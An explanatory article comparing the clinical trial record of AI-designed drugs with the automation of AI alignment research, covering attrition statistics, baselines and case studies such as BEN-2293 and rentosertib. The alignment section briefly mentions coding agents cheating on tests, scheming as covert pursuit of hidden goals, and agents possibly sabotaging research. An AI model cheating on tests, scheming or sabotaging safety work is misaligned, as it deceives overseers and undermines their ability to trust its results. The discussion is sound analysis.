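# When early measures improve and late failures do not: AI-designed drugs and automated alignment research

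## How drugs and alignment methods are tested before use

Drug development, the process of turning an idea about a disease into a medicine doctors can prescribe, takes ten years or more, and most candidates drop out along the way. Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in the early steps to choose which proteins to act on and to design molecules that act on them. The record is still small, but so far these candidates have passed first-in-human safety trials more often than other candidates and failed trials of efficacy (whether the drug works) about as often.

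AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is a much younger field. Its researchers have also begun to hand work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. These agents now propose and run alignment experiments. Researchers score that work on tests they can run today, but they care about how future systems will behave once people rely on them, and nobody can measure that in advance. Drug developers have long worked with a gap between early tests and final results, so their experience may be useful here.

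### From target to medicine

A drug project usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body, nearly always a protein, on which the drug should act. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* (Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues, 2019) gives two conditions for a good target. It must play a causal role in the disease, and it must be "druggable", meaning that a small molecule or an antibody can bind to it and change what it does. A protein can be a known cause of disease for decades before researchers find a way to drug it. Biologists have known since 1982 that Ras proteins can drive cancer, but Ras became a feasible target only recently, after researchers found a new pocket on the protein where a drug could bind (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*).

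Evidence that a protein helps cause a disease comes from genetics, from cells in a dish and from animals with an imitation of the disease. This evidence can mislead because so few proteins have a causal role in any given disease. Hingorani and colleagues assume that about 100 of 20,000 protein-coding genes do, or one in 200. Suppose laboratories test 200,000 protein–disease pairs at random, with experiments that detect 80% of the real links and give false positives for 5% of the other pairs. They will find 800 of the 1,000 real links along with 9,950 false ones, so about 93% of their discoveries will be wrong. Laboratories do not choose at random, but Hingorani and colleagues suspect that the true odds are not much better. A wrong target can therefore easily pass this stage. According to *Target mRNA inhibition by oligonucleotide drugs in man*, final confirmation of a target comes only when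 patients take the drug in Phase II.

Next, chemists need a molecule. Singhera and colleagues cite an estimate of around 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, far too many to test. Laboratories instead screen large collections, in automated assays or by computer (a "virtual screen" calculates how well each molecule would fit the protein's binding pocket), then repeatedly modify the hits. The review *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* lists the properties they try to improve: how tightly the molecule binds, whether it also binds to other proteins, how well it dissolves, and what the body does with it. If a molecule fails at this stage, the chemists have not yet found a good enough one and can make another.

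Before anyone takes the compound, researchers must use laboratory and animal studies to find out whether it could cause serious harm. *Step 2*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls for detailed information on dosing and toxicity from these studies. An older FDA handbook, *Pre-Clinical Research*, adds screening for damage to genes and measurements of how the body absorbs, breaks down and gets rid of the drug. A failure at this stage usually points to a problem with the molecule, which may be poisonous at a useful dose or leave the blood too quickly. If the results look acceptable, the developer applies for permission to begin human trials, and the FDA has 30 days to review the application.

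Human trials come in three phases. In the table, the numbers of participants come from FDA's *Step 3* and the durations from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024).

| Stage | Main purpose | People in one study | Average length of stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Toxicity and dosing | None | 31 months |
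| Phase I | Safety, dose, how the body handles the drug | 20 to 100 | 28 months |
| Phase II | First evidence of efficacy, short-term side effects | Up to several hundred | 34 months |
| Phase III | Confirmation of benefit, rarer side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 38 months |
| Regulatory review | Decision on all the evidence | None | 16 months |

The stages overlap, so adding up the last column does not give the total time. The average intervals between the start of one stage and the start of the next add up to just under ten years, not counting the search for a target and a molecule.

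A candidate fails Phase I if people cannot tolerate a useful dose, or if too little of the drug reaches the place where it should act. In Phase II, candidates usually fail because patients who take the drug do not improve enough. These trials are small and, according to the FDA's guide, cannot establish a benefit, but they give developers enough information to plan the next phase. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo (a dummy treatment), an existing treatment or both, in a larger and more varied group. According to the Merck Manual, this group should resemble the patients who would eventually use the drug. A promising Phase II result may shrink or disappear in Phase III, and a rare harm may appear for the first time. Companies also drop some candidates for commercial reasons.

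The regulator then reviews the file. According to the FDA's guide, a developer needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before applying, but practice has become looser. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of supporting studies was one.

### Proxies and what they predict

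Patients want to feel better, function better or live longer. That is the downstream outcome, which all the earlier tests should predict. A proxy is a quantity that people measure because the downstream outcome is too slow, costly or dangerous to measure directly. Binding strength and tumour growth in a mouse are both proxies. Even a late trial may rely on a proxy if it uses a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, in place of survival.

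Attrition is the loss of candidates at successive stages. It can be described by the conditional success rate, which is the share of candidates entering a stage that pass it (Sertkaya and colleagues call this the "transition success probability"). In an invented example, 100 candidates enter Phase I, 60 go on to Phase II, and 24 of those go on to Phase III. The conditional success rate of Phase II is 24 out of 60, or 40%, while the share of all the original candidates that pass it is 24%. If better chemistry raised the number passing Phase I from 60 to 80 and the Phase II rate stayed at 40%, 32 candidates would reach Phase III instead of 24, but a candidate entering Phase II would be no more likely to pass it than before.

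The value of a good early score depends on the test's predictive validity. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, define this as the degree to which a test's ranking of candidates would match their ranking on a later, more definitive measure, given large enough samples. They express it as a correlation coefficient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Predictive validity differs from reliability, because an assay can give the same result every time without predicting how a drug will affect patients.

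Developers check most of their decisions only against the next stage of testing, and Scannell and Bosley point out that this stage is itself a proxy. Suppose a laboratory score correlates strongly with results in animals but hardly at all with eventual approval. The animal results will make the laboratory's choices look excellent, but the proportion of approvable drugs among the surviving candidates will not have risen.

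Scannell, Bosley and colleagues explain in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* why a test's predictive validity can rarely be measured. Only a tiny fraction of candidate drugs are ever tested in people, and those are the ones the early tests favoured. Some of the rejected candidates might have been good drugs, but nobody finds out. For the candidates that do go forward, it can take years and sometimes decades to learn whether the early test was any good.

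### A good molecule and the right target

A drug can fail because the molecule binds weakly, hits other proteins, or never reaches the right tissue. It can also fail when the molecule does what its designers wanted, because acting on that target does not help treat the disease. Laboratory tests and Phase I trials mostly assess the molecule itself. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether acting on the target helps treat the disease.

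Faults of the molecule and faults of the target are not always distinct, and toxicity can come from either. *Systematic interrogation of diverse Omic data* includes safety among the properties of a target because altering the protein may itself do serious harm, which a more precise molecule would not prevent.

A drug can fail to show efficacy in a trial even when its target does play a role in the disease, because the dose was too low or the investigators enrolled the wrong patients. Hingorani and colleagues call a failure of efficacy, in effect, "an expensive demonstration that the target plays no role in the disease". That is too strong as a general rule, and their calculations assume that bad target choice is the only reason drugs fail in trials. *Six decades of evidence*, one side of an exchange about animal testing, accepts that decisions about matters such as dose and patient selection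 may contribute to failures of efficacy but denies that anyone has shown them to be the main cause. The target is more likely to be the problem when investigators can show that the drug reached it in patients and changed its activity, but the patients still did not improve.

### Alignment research and its automation

Developers train a modern AI model on examples and feedback rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot look up what it will do in a new situation. Alignment research tries to ensure that the model does what people intended. The faults it addresses range from a coding agent cheating on the tests it should pass to the more worrying "scheming". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. The paper's four authors work at the AI Security Institute,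 a British government body.

Some alignment researchers produce training methods, which change how a model behaves. Others produce evaluations, which test whether it behaves well. Someone must then combine the evidence into a safety assessment, a judgement of how likely it is that a system is safe to release. One form is the "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists published work on safety cases, including several items with "sketch" in the title, and notes that none of the cited work on alignment safety cases has been formally peer reviewed.

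A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models or methods. Benchmarks suit research on making models more capable because, as Bowkis and colleagues observe, the properties this research targets are generally easy to measure. Researchers train a model, score it, adjust the training and repeat.

Researchers can run the same loop on an alignment benchmark, but the score there is a proxy for whether the deployed system takes harmful actions that nobody intended. Developers cannot safely test this directly by putting a very capable system where it could do serious damage. Instead they use honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on weaker models. They also study "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given some fault. Someone then has to decide what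 the results imply for the system to be deployed. Bowkis and colleagues class this as a "fuzzy" task, one without clear criteria for a right answer, and they think human judgement on it is systematically flawed.

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason for using AI to do alignment research. Learning to build very capable AI safely may take an enormous amount of labour, and human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up work on capabilities while only people work on safety, those people may run out of time.

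An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and revises experiments to make AI systems behave as intended. People can hand over only part of the research to such agents. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents improve scores on alignment metrics (experiments of this sort have already taken place), build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the goals and assemble the safety assessment. Later, agents invent new metrics and draft assessments themselves, and people act more like a funder reviewing the work it has paid for. Each generation of agents helps to assess the next, which is then added to the research effort if the assessment is good enough. Carlsmith uses the word "hand-off" only when people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring the quality or safety of the research.

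This process can fail obviously, when nobody finds a method that works. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on a less visible failure, in which developers deploy an unsafe system because they were convinced by research that contains an undetected error. This can happen without any sabotage by the agents.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the work. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, with experiments whose results people can check, and he expects automation to go fairly well there. He has more doubts about conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking hard about it, but he hopes automated experimenters could help improve the checking. Bowkis and colleagues object that apparently clear-cut experiments are full of judgement calls, such as which bad behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. Physicists could tolerate mistakes of that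 kind because later experiments exposed them, but in alignment the correction might come only after deployment. How well automation goes therefore depends heavily on how far people can check an agent's work against something other than their own impression of it.

Drug development and alignment research begin in similar ways. A drug developer chooses a target, designs a molecule and scores it in the laboratory and in animals. An alignment researcher chooses a property, such as honesty, designs a training method and scores it on benchmarks and current models. The drug is then tested in growing numbers of people, and doctors observe the late outcome, or something close to it, before general use. The alignment method undergoes a safety assessment, and the developers decide whether to deploy. AI has entered both processes near the beginning, where scores come back quickly. The question is what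 an improvement in those early scores would imply about late outcomes.

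## What the trial record of AI-designed drugs shows

Most claims about the clinical success of AI-designed drugs go back to one paper, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, which Jayatunga and colleagues published in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024. They searched the lists of drugs under development at more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, those built around AI, and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. They defined "AI-discovered" broadly, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney-disease research that summarises the study. The definition covered small molecules, vaccines and biological drugs such as antibodies, as well as older drugs that AI had matched to a new disease and compounds aimed at a target that AI had picked out. About half of the studies were in cancer.

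By the end of 2023, the cut-off date given in *Redefining drug discovery*, 24 of the compounds had completed Phase I and 21 had passed (87.5%). Of the ten with Phase II results, four had passed (40%). Jayatunga and colleagues reported the Phase I rate as 80–90%, well above the historical range, which reviews usually quote as 40–65%. They judged the Phase II rate comparable to the historical average. Singhera and colleagues report that 67 of the 75 compounds were still in trials in 2023.

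The study has ties to Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy. Meier, Markey and van Langen present the analysis on BCG's website in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, and the trade press covered it as BCG research, for example in Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024). BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it gains if AI appears to work. That is a good reason to check the method, although a firm that only wanted publicity would probably not have featured the Phase II figure.

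### How much 24 and ten results can establish

With so few candidates, luck could have moved either observed rate a long way. An exact 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson method) gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. It excludes a low rate if that rate would produce a result this good or better less than 2.5% of the time, and a high rate if that rate would produce a result this poor or worse less than 2.5% of the time.

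The interval runs from 68% to 97% for 21 passes out of 24, and from 12% to 74% for four out of ten. Both intervals assume that the candidates are independent. Some probably came from the same company and the same software, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The Phase I result holds up under this test, but only narrowly. If the true Phase I pass rate for AI-discovered drugs were 65%, the top of the historical range, 21 or more out of 24 would pass only about one time in 75, so luck alone is a poor explanation. But the lower end of the interval is less than three percentage points above 65%, and it would drop to 63% if one of the candidates that passed had failed instead.

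Four passes out of ten in Phase II could mean that AI has doubled the pass rate, done nothing for efficacy, or even modestly lowered the pass rate. If the true rate were 29%, one of the historical averages in use, four or more out of ten would pass about a third of the time. If the true rate were 60%, about double that average, four or fewer would pass about one time in six. If it were 20%, four or more would pass about one time in eight.

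Ten results are enough to exclude the extremes. A true success rate above 74% is hard to reconcile with six failures, so AI-discovered drugs almost certainly pass Phase II less often than the 24 passed Phase I, and AI has not made efficacy failures rare. It is still unclear whether AI has raised the rate by a smaller amount, say from 30% to 40%, which would still delight drug developers.

A standard formula gives the number of results that would settle it. If the baseline is a fixed rate p₀ and the true rate is p₁, the number needed is about

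n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

This gives an 80% chance (the study's "power") of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With p₀ at 0.30 and p₁ at 0.40, the bracket is 1.31, its square is 1.72, and n is 172. The table gives n for some other comparisons.

| True Phase II rate of AI drugs | Compared with | Phase II results needed |
|---|---|---|
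| 40% | A fixed baseline of 30% | About 170 |
| 40% | A fixed baseline of 29% | About 140 |
| 50% | A fixed baseline of 40% | About 190 |
| 40% | A comparison group whose true rate is 30% | About 360 in each group |
| 60% | A fixed baseline of 30% | Between 20 and 25 |

A very large effect would become visible soon, as the last row shows. A ten-point effect will take much longer, and the first row understates the number of results needed because it is calculated as if the baseline were known exactly. If researchers have to estimate both rates from samples, as in the fourth row, they need about 360 results in each group.

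### Which historical average

The historical Phase II success rate is not known exactly. Singhera and colleagues put it at about 40%, so the AI cohort's 40% looks ordinary. The financial data company PitchBook used 29%. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, PitchBook therefore counted the AI cohort's rate as an improvement, and suggested that the overall probability of success might rise from about 8% to 18% if the early results persist. Singhera and colleagues and PitchBook agreed on the AI drugs' success rate and differed only in the average they compared it with. The gap between those averages is as large as the effect in the first row of the table.

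A large data set supports the lower figure. The trade association BIO and two data companies examined 9,985 moves from one stage to the next between 2006 and 2015, in 7,455 drug programmes at 1,103 companies. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports their finding that 30.7% of candidates in Phase II went on to Phase III, the lowest rate of any stage. Multiplying the rates for the three phases and for regulatory review gave an overall approval rate of 9.6%.

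Estimates of the baseline success rate differ even when they draw on large data sets, so a writer who wants a particular baseline can usually find one. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, used 406,038 trial records covering more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. They warned that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from databases curated by the industry, which risked selection bias. The overall success rate usually quoted from their work, for example in *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, is 13.8%. That is about 44% higher than BIO's 9.6%, though their period includes almost all of the same years. *Need for NAMs* (2026) pooled 25 publications on clinical failure going back to 1963, with samples ranging from 58 to 21,143 compounds and periods from two to 16 years.

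The share of cancer drugs also affects the comparison. The success rates quoted from Wong and colleagues are 3.4% for cancer drugs and 20.9% for other drugs. About half of the AI cohort was in cancer, so a fair baseline for it should be lower than the industry average, and the 40% should look better against it.

This correction is small because the industry average already includes many cancer programmes. The three percentages together imply that cancer made up about 41% of the programmes, so a cohort that was half cancer would have an expected success rate from Phase I to approval of about 12%, against 13.8% overall. In the BIO analysis, psychiatry had the lowest Phase II success rate of the 14 disease areas, at 24%, so the rate for cancer was at least that. A half-cancer cohort would then have a Phase II baseline of roughly 27% to 31%.

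Other features of the cohort, by contrast, make success more likely. It includes vaccines, and vaccines for infectious disease have an overall success rate of 33.4% in the same data. It also includes older drugs with a new use, which people had already taken and which were therefore unlikely to show unexpected safety problems in Phase I. An average for new drugs is too low a baseline for these candidates. Most of the remaining AI programmes pursue targets that biologists already knew, which also makes an early safety failure less likely. A proper baseline would match each AI candidate with ordinary candidates of the same type, in the same disease and with a similar target, but the historical range of 40–65% is not matched on any of these.

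### What "AI-discovered" means

The comparison also requires separating AI-discovered drugs from others, and no regulator does this. Neither ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of trials, nor the FDA's approval records have a category for them, so every count depends on the definition its compilers chose. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that advises life-science companies on AI, describes uses that range from software proposing a new target and generating the molecule to software only speeding up one step of an otherwise conventional project, such as screening a library of compounds.

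The companies are as hard to classify as the drugs. BiopharmaTrend's *Beyond Legacy Tools* found that in early 2025 the industry still had no robust definition of an AI drug discovery company. Chemists were using statistical models and some machine learning long before anyone called a company AI-native, so drugs in the historical baseline often benefited from such tools too. Because Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of AI-native companies, a drug that a large pharmaceutical company designed in-house with AI would normally count as an ordinary drug. Both problems make the two groups more alike, which would tend to hide any real advantage of AI-designed drugs.

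The number of AI-designed drugs in trials depends heavily on which drugs are given that label. One industry tracker that IntuitionLabs cites counted roughly two dozen AI-designed programmes in clinical development in late 2023, while Jayatunga and colleagues counted 67 compounds in trials that year. The tracker's figure had risen to more than 173 by early 2026, and some of that growth may come from companies' willingness to use the label.

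The definition is so broad that the 40% figure for Phase II combines tests of three different abilities. A trial of a compound that conventional chemists made for a target chosen by AI tests whether AI can choose targets. A trial of a compound that AI designed for a familiar target tests whether AI can design molecules. A trial of an old drug for a new use tests whether AI can match drugs to diseases. AI could be good at one of these tasks and bad at another without the overall figure showing it, and ten results are far too few to assess each task separately.

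### Passes, failures and unfinished trials

Saying that a candidate "passed" a phase can mean either that the trial met its goals or that the developer started the next phase. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* uses the second meaning. It counted a Phase I trial as a success if a Phase II trial of the drug was recruiting, under way or complete, and applied the same rule between Phases II and III. If development stopped for two years or more, it counted the drug as a commercial failure, separate from medical failures of safety or efficacy.

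BIO's 30.7% is the share of candidates that advanced to Phase III. The reviews that repeat the four out of ten figure, including those by Singhera and colleagues and the kidney researchers, do not say how a "pass" was defined. If it meant a trial with good results, comparing 40% with 30.7% is biased in favor of the AI drugs, because some drugs with good results never enter Phase III.

The two rules often give different answers for the same drug. DSP-1181, usually described as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, was stopped after Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that it had a favourable safety profile and notes that drugs are often stopped because of business strategy or competition. IntuitionLabs reports that it did not meet the study's criteria. It could therefore reasonably be counted as a Phase I success or a failure, and counting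 one drug as a failure instead of a success is enough to pull the Phase I interval down into the historical range.

Phase II results are also hard to classify as successes or failures. In May 2025 the AI-native company Recursion dropped a candidate despite an earlier positive signal in Phase II, so the candidate passes under the first rule and fails under the second. Some Phase II trials, including one of the best-known trials of an AI-designed drug, have safety as their primary endpoint and measure efficacy only as a secondary one. Such a trial can meet its primary endpoint without establishing that the drug works. Phase II also has fewer results, only ten, so one debatable classification can move the success rate from 40% to 30% or 50%, a change equal to most of the gap between the two historical baselines.

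Commercial decisions probably affect the AI cohort more than the average drug. Small companies with little money drop programmes that a large company would have continued. Counting these programmes as failures makes AI drugs look worse than they are, in both phases. Excluding them may make AI drugs look better than they are, because a company that has seen disappointing data has good reason to announce a "strategic" change of priorities.

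Unfinished trials can also bias a success rate, and the direction is hard to predict. The early rate may be too low because failing trials can stop early and be counted first. It may also be too low if a drug counts as a success only when its next phase starts, which can be a year or more after good Phase II results. But if companies announce good results within weeks and delay bad ones, the early rate may be too high. Only ten of the 75 compounds had Phase II results, so even a modest difference in timing between good and bad results could have changed the 40% rate substantially.

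Most of this information comes from the companies themselves. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* lists the reliance on company disclosures among the limits of the Jayatunga study, along with the small cohort, the immature Phase II data and the inconsistent use of the label. BCG's earlier survey of 24 AI-native companies, *AI Drug Discovery*, allowed for over-reporting by AI companies when it compared their pipelines with those of large drug makers, and found detailed information on targets for only about a quarter of the programmes. A company can also delete a failed programme from its website, and a bankrupt company may no longer have a website. Both would make the surviving record look too good, especially for Phase I, where a small company can drop a drug with little publicity.

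The likely biases in Phase I mostly favour AI, because the count includes drugs with familiar targets and older drugs with known safety, and leaves out unannounced failures. Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so they don't show that the advantage is an artefact. In Phase II the biases point in both directions, and there is no good way to tell whether they favour AI overall.

### A comparison with similar companies

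The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that sells data and trial services to drug makers, has made a better-designed comparison than one against a historical average. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that the institute's analysts compared AI-enabled programmes at "emerging biopharma" companies, the industry's smaller firms, with programmes at firms of the same segment and size that did not use AI. They verified that AI had been involved instead of relying on a broad sample of companies' own claims.

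In the most recent three-year window, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I, which Roland calls a substantial advantage over the comparison group. In Phase II, the two groups had similar success rates. Too few programmes had been through Phase III to analyse. Industry-wide success rates had not changed from the year before.

This comparison addresses some of the objections to the earlier study. The comparison group is recent and consists of companies under similar financial pressure, so old data and small budgets are less likely to explain the difference. The Phase I advantage remains but is smaller than the 87.5% suggested. As Roland describes it, the matching covers company type and size but not the disease, target or kind of drug, and most of the AI programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. The two studies also cover overlapping years and probably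 many of the same drugs, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

The main weakness is that neither Roland's article nor the public summary of the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) gives the size of the cohort, which Roland describes as "relatively small". If the 75% stood for 18 passes out of 24, the exact interval would run from 53% to 90% and would include nearly half of the historical range. If it stood for 75 out of 100, the interval would run from 65% to 83%. Without the number of programmes in each group, readers cannot check how firm the Phase I advantage is, or how large a Phase II difference would be consistent with "on par".

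Roland also argues that the gain in Phase I looks like a real gain for the pipeline. If AI merely hurried weak programmes through Phase I, they would fail later and the Phase II success rate would drop, which it did not. This reasoning is sound only if the parity in Phase II is real, and a small cohort can hide a moderate fall as easily as a moderate rise.

### How far the newest count gets

Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues give a more recent count of AI-enabled drugs across the industry in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 abstract for the American Society of Clinical Oncology, but they do not measure success. IntuitionLabs reports that they found 117 drugs from 63 companies in human trials, using data up to 1 December 2025. Sixty had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II.

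Most of the other drugs were still in earlier stages, so eight out of 117 (6.8%) is not a conditional success rate. The count of completed trials also cannot be used to update the success rates of 21 out of 24 and four out of ten, because a completed trial may have succeeded or failed.

The evidence is arriving slowly. Two years after the Jayatunga study's cut-off, a separate survey found eight completed Phase II programmes, fewer than the ten in the earlier paper. The total cannot have shrunk, so the two teams must have used different rules for which drugs to include or when a phase is complete. On either count, the field has about one-twentieth of the 170 results needed to distinguish a 40% pass rate from a fixed baseline of 30%. Even if all 117 drugs finished Phase II, there would still be too few results.

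Several writers have nevertheless treated the lack of a visible difference as evidence that AI-designed drugs and other drugs perform equally well. A 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, quoted by IntuitionLabs, stated that AI-discovered drugs had experienced "similar levels of phase 2 trial failure" to other drugs. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* likewise describes their progress through clinical development as much like that of conventional compounds, though it adds that firm conclusions would be premature. To show that the drugs perform similarly, researchers would have to rule out a difference large enough to matter. If the true pass rate for AI drugs were 30%, ruling out a rate as high as 40% would take about 180 results, slightly more than it would take to detect an improvement of that size.

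There is fairly good evidence that AI-designed drugs do better than other drugs in Phase I, although the size of the advantage is uncertain and part of it may be due to the choice of programmes. Nobody has shown whether they also do better in Phase II.

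## Where individual AI-designed drugs failed or advanced

The six programmes below cover the three jobs that the pooled success rates combine: choosing a target, designing a molecule and matching an existing compound to a disease. They are among the best-known in the field, so the ratio of failures to successes among them is not evidence of how often AI-designed drugs fail in general.

| Drug and developer | Disease | What AI contributed | Position in December 2026 |
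|---|---|---|---|
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Choice of target | Dropped after Phase IIa |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Cerebral cavernous malformation | Match of a known compound to the disease | Dropped after Phase II |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | Choice of target | Dropped after Phase I |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Design of the molecule | Dropped after Phase I |
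| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Choice of target and design of the molecule | In Phase III |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, Schrödinger and Takeda) | Psoriasis | Design of the molecule, though the label is disputed | Under FDA review |

### Three drugs that did not help patients

BenevolentAI, a London company, built software that searches papers and biomedical data for links between proteins and diseases. For atopic dermatitis, the most common form of eczema, the software suggested the Trk receptors as a target. Nerve growth factor and related molecules act through these receptors. The company developed a cream, BEN-2293, to block all three Trk receptors, hoping to relieve both itch and inflammation.

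The decisive trial was a Phase IIa study (a small, early Phase II) in 91 people with mild to moderate eczema. In April 2023 BenevolentAI announced that the cream had met its primary endpoint of safety but had not reduced itch or inflammation significantly more than a placebo. The company dropped the cream and soon afterwards announced plans to cut about half its staff. The choice of target is the more likely reason for the failure, since the molecule blocked the receptors in the laboratory. But too little of the drug may have got through the skin, and only measurements of Trk activity in the patients' skin could rule that out.

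The founders of Recursion, a Utah company, studied cells in which they had switched off a gene whose loss causes an inherited form of cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain and may bleed. They used image-analysis software to look for compounds that made these cells look normal again. One was tempol, an antioxidant that chemists had known for decades. It also reduced the number of lesions in mice, and Recursion developed it as REC-994.

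In Phase II, 62 patients took one of two doses or a placebo for a year. REC-994 met the primary endpoint, which was again safety. In September 2024 Recursion also reported that brain scans showed signs of smaller lesions in patients on the higher dose, although neither patients nor their doctors reported any improvement. With only about 20 people in each group, such a difference can easily arise by chance. Longer follow-up did not confirm it, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. REC-994 is the candidate mentioned earlier that counts as a Phase II success under one rule and a failure under the other. Patients could safely take it for a year, so the mistake was probably to assume that a drug that corrects the appearance of cells will also treat the disease, although too low a dose would have produced the same result.

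Recursion is using a similar approach with another drug, REC-4881, described in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026), an article in the trade publication PharmaVoice. Recursion licensed the drug from Takeda after AI had matched it to familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that causes hundreds or thousands of precancerous growths in the bowel. In a trial due to finish in 2027, the median patient's polyp burden fell by 43% over three months. That is a larger early effect than REC-994 showed, but like REC-994's it is a measurement of lesions, and the trial has no placebo group.

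Verge Genomics looked for drug targets in human tissue, partly because animal models of brain disease have a poor record. Its software compared gene activity in tissue from people with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The software identified PIKfyve, an enzyme that helps cells sort and dispose of their contents, and Verge developed VRG50635 to block it. The drug never got beyond Phase I, and Bilodeau counts it among the field's high-profile setbacks.

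The last trial of VRG50635 enrolled people with ALS and looked for signs that the drug was working. Verge reportedly stopped in December 2024 because it saw none. A count by phase would record this as a Phase I failure, which usually suggests a problem with safety or dosing, but the problem was efficacy. The failure is weak evidence against Verge's method, because almost every drug tried in ALS has failed. It is also unclear whether PIKfyve was the wrong target or the drug affected it too little in the brain and spinal cord.

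### DSP-1181 and the missing explanation

Exscientia, a British company, designed DSP-1181 with the Japanese drug maker now called Sumitomo Pharma. The drug targeted a serotonin receptor that existing psychiatric drugs already acted on, so the programme mainly tested whether AI could design a molecule quickly. The partners said the design work took less than a year, compared with the usual four and a half years. The drug entered Phase I in January 2020 as a possible treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and Sumitomo later dropped it.

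The reports that DSP-1181 had a favourable safety profile and that it did not meet the study's criteria could both be true, because a company's criteria for continuing can include the amount of drug in the blood, the strength of its effect or the likely sales. No trial tested whether the drug relieved the disorder. Its record is therefore not evidence against the target, and is doubtful evidence against the molecule. It does show that AI can get a compound into human trials quickly without bringing a treatment any closer.

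Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Drug Discovery* that the market values of BenevolentAI, Exscientia and Recursion fell after early clinical results did not meet the expectations set when the companies raised money. Recursion bought Exscientia in 2024.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test so far of AI's ability to do both main parts of drug discovery. The disease stiffens the lungs with scar tissue, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine's software analysed patterns of gene activity and proposed the protein TNIK as a target. Chemists already knew the protein well, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites one of the trial's lead investigators as saying that nobody had linked it to fibrosis.

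A second AI system then generated molecules to fit TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the molecules had to form hydrogen bonds with the protein's "hinge region", and that the design included a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket nearby. Insilico went from looking for a target to choosing a candidate in about 18 months. The original paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that the drug reduced fibrosis in animals and that a Phase I trial in 78 healthy people found it safe and tolerable.

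The Phase IIa trial in China enrolled 71 patients and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients could continue their usual medicines. As with BEN-2293 and REC-994, the primary endpoint was safety. The main evidence of efficacy came from a secondary endpoint, forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a deep breath.

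Xu and colleagues, who published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, found that FVC rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% CI 10.9 to 185.9 ml) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group (95% CI −116.1 to 75.6 ml). The difference is about 119 ml, with a rough 95% interval of −10 to +250 ml if the two groups are treated as independent. That range includes both no effect and a very large one. Testing three doses also made it more likely that at least one group would look good by luck.

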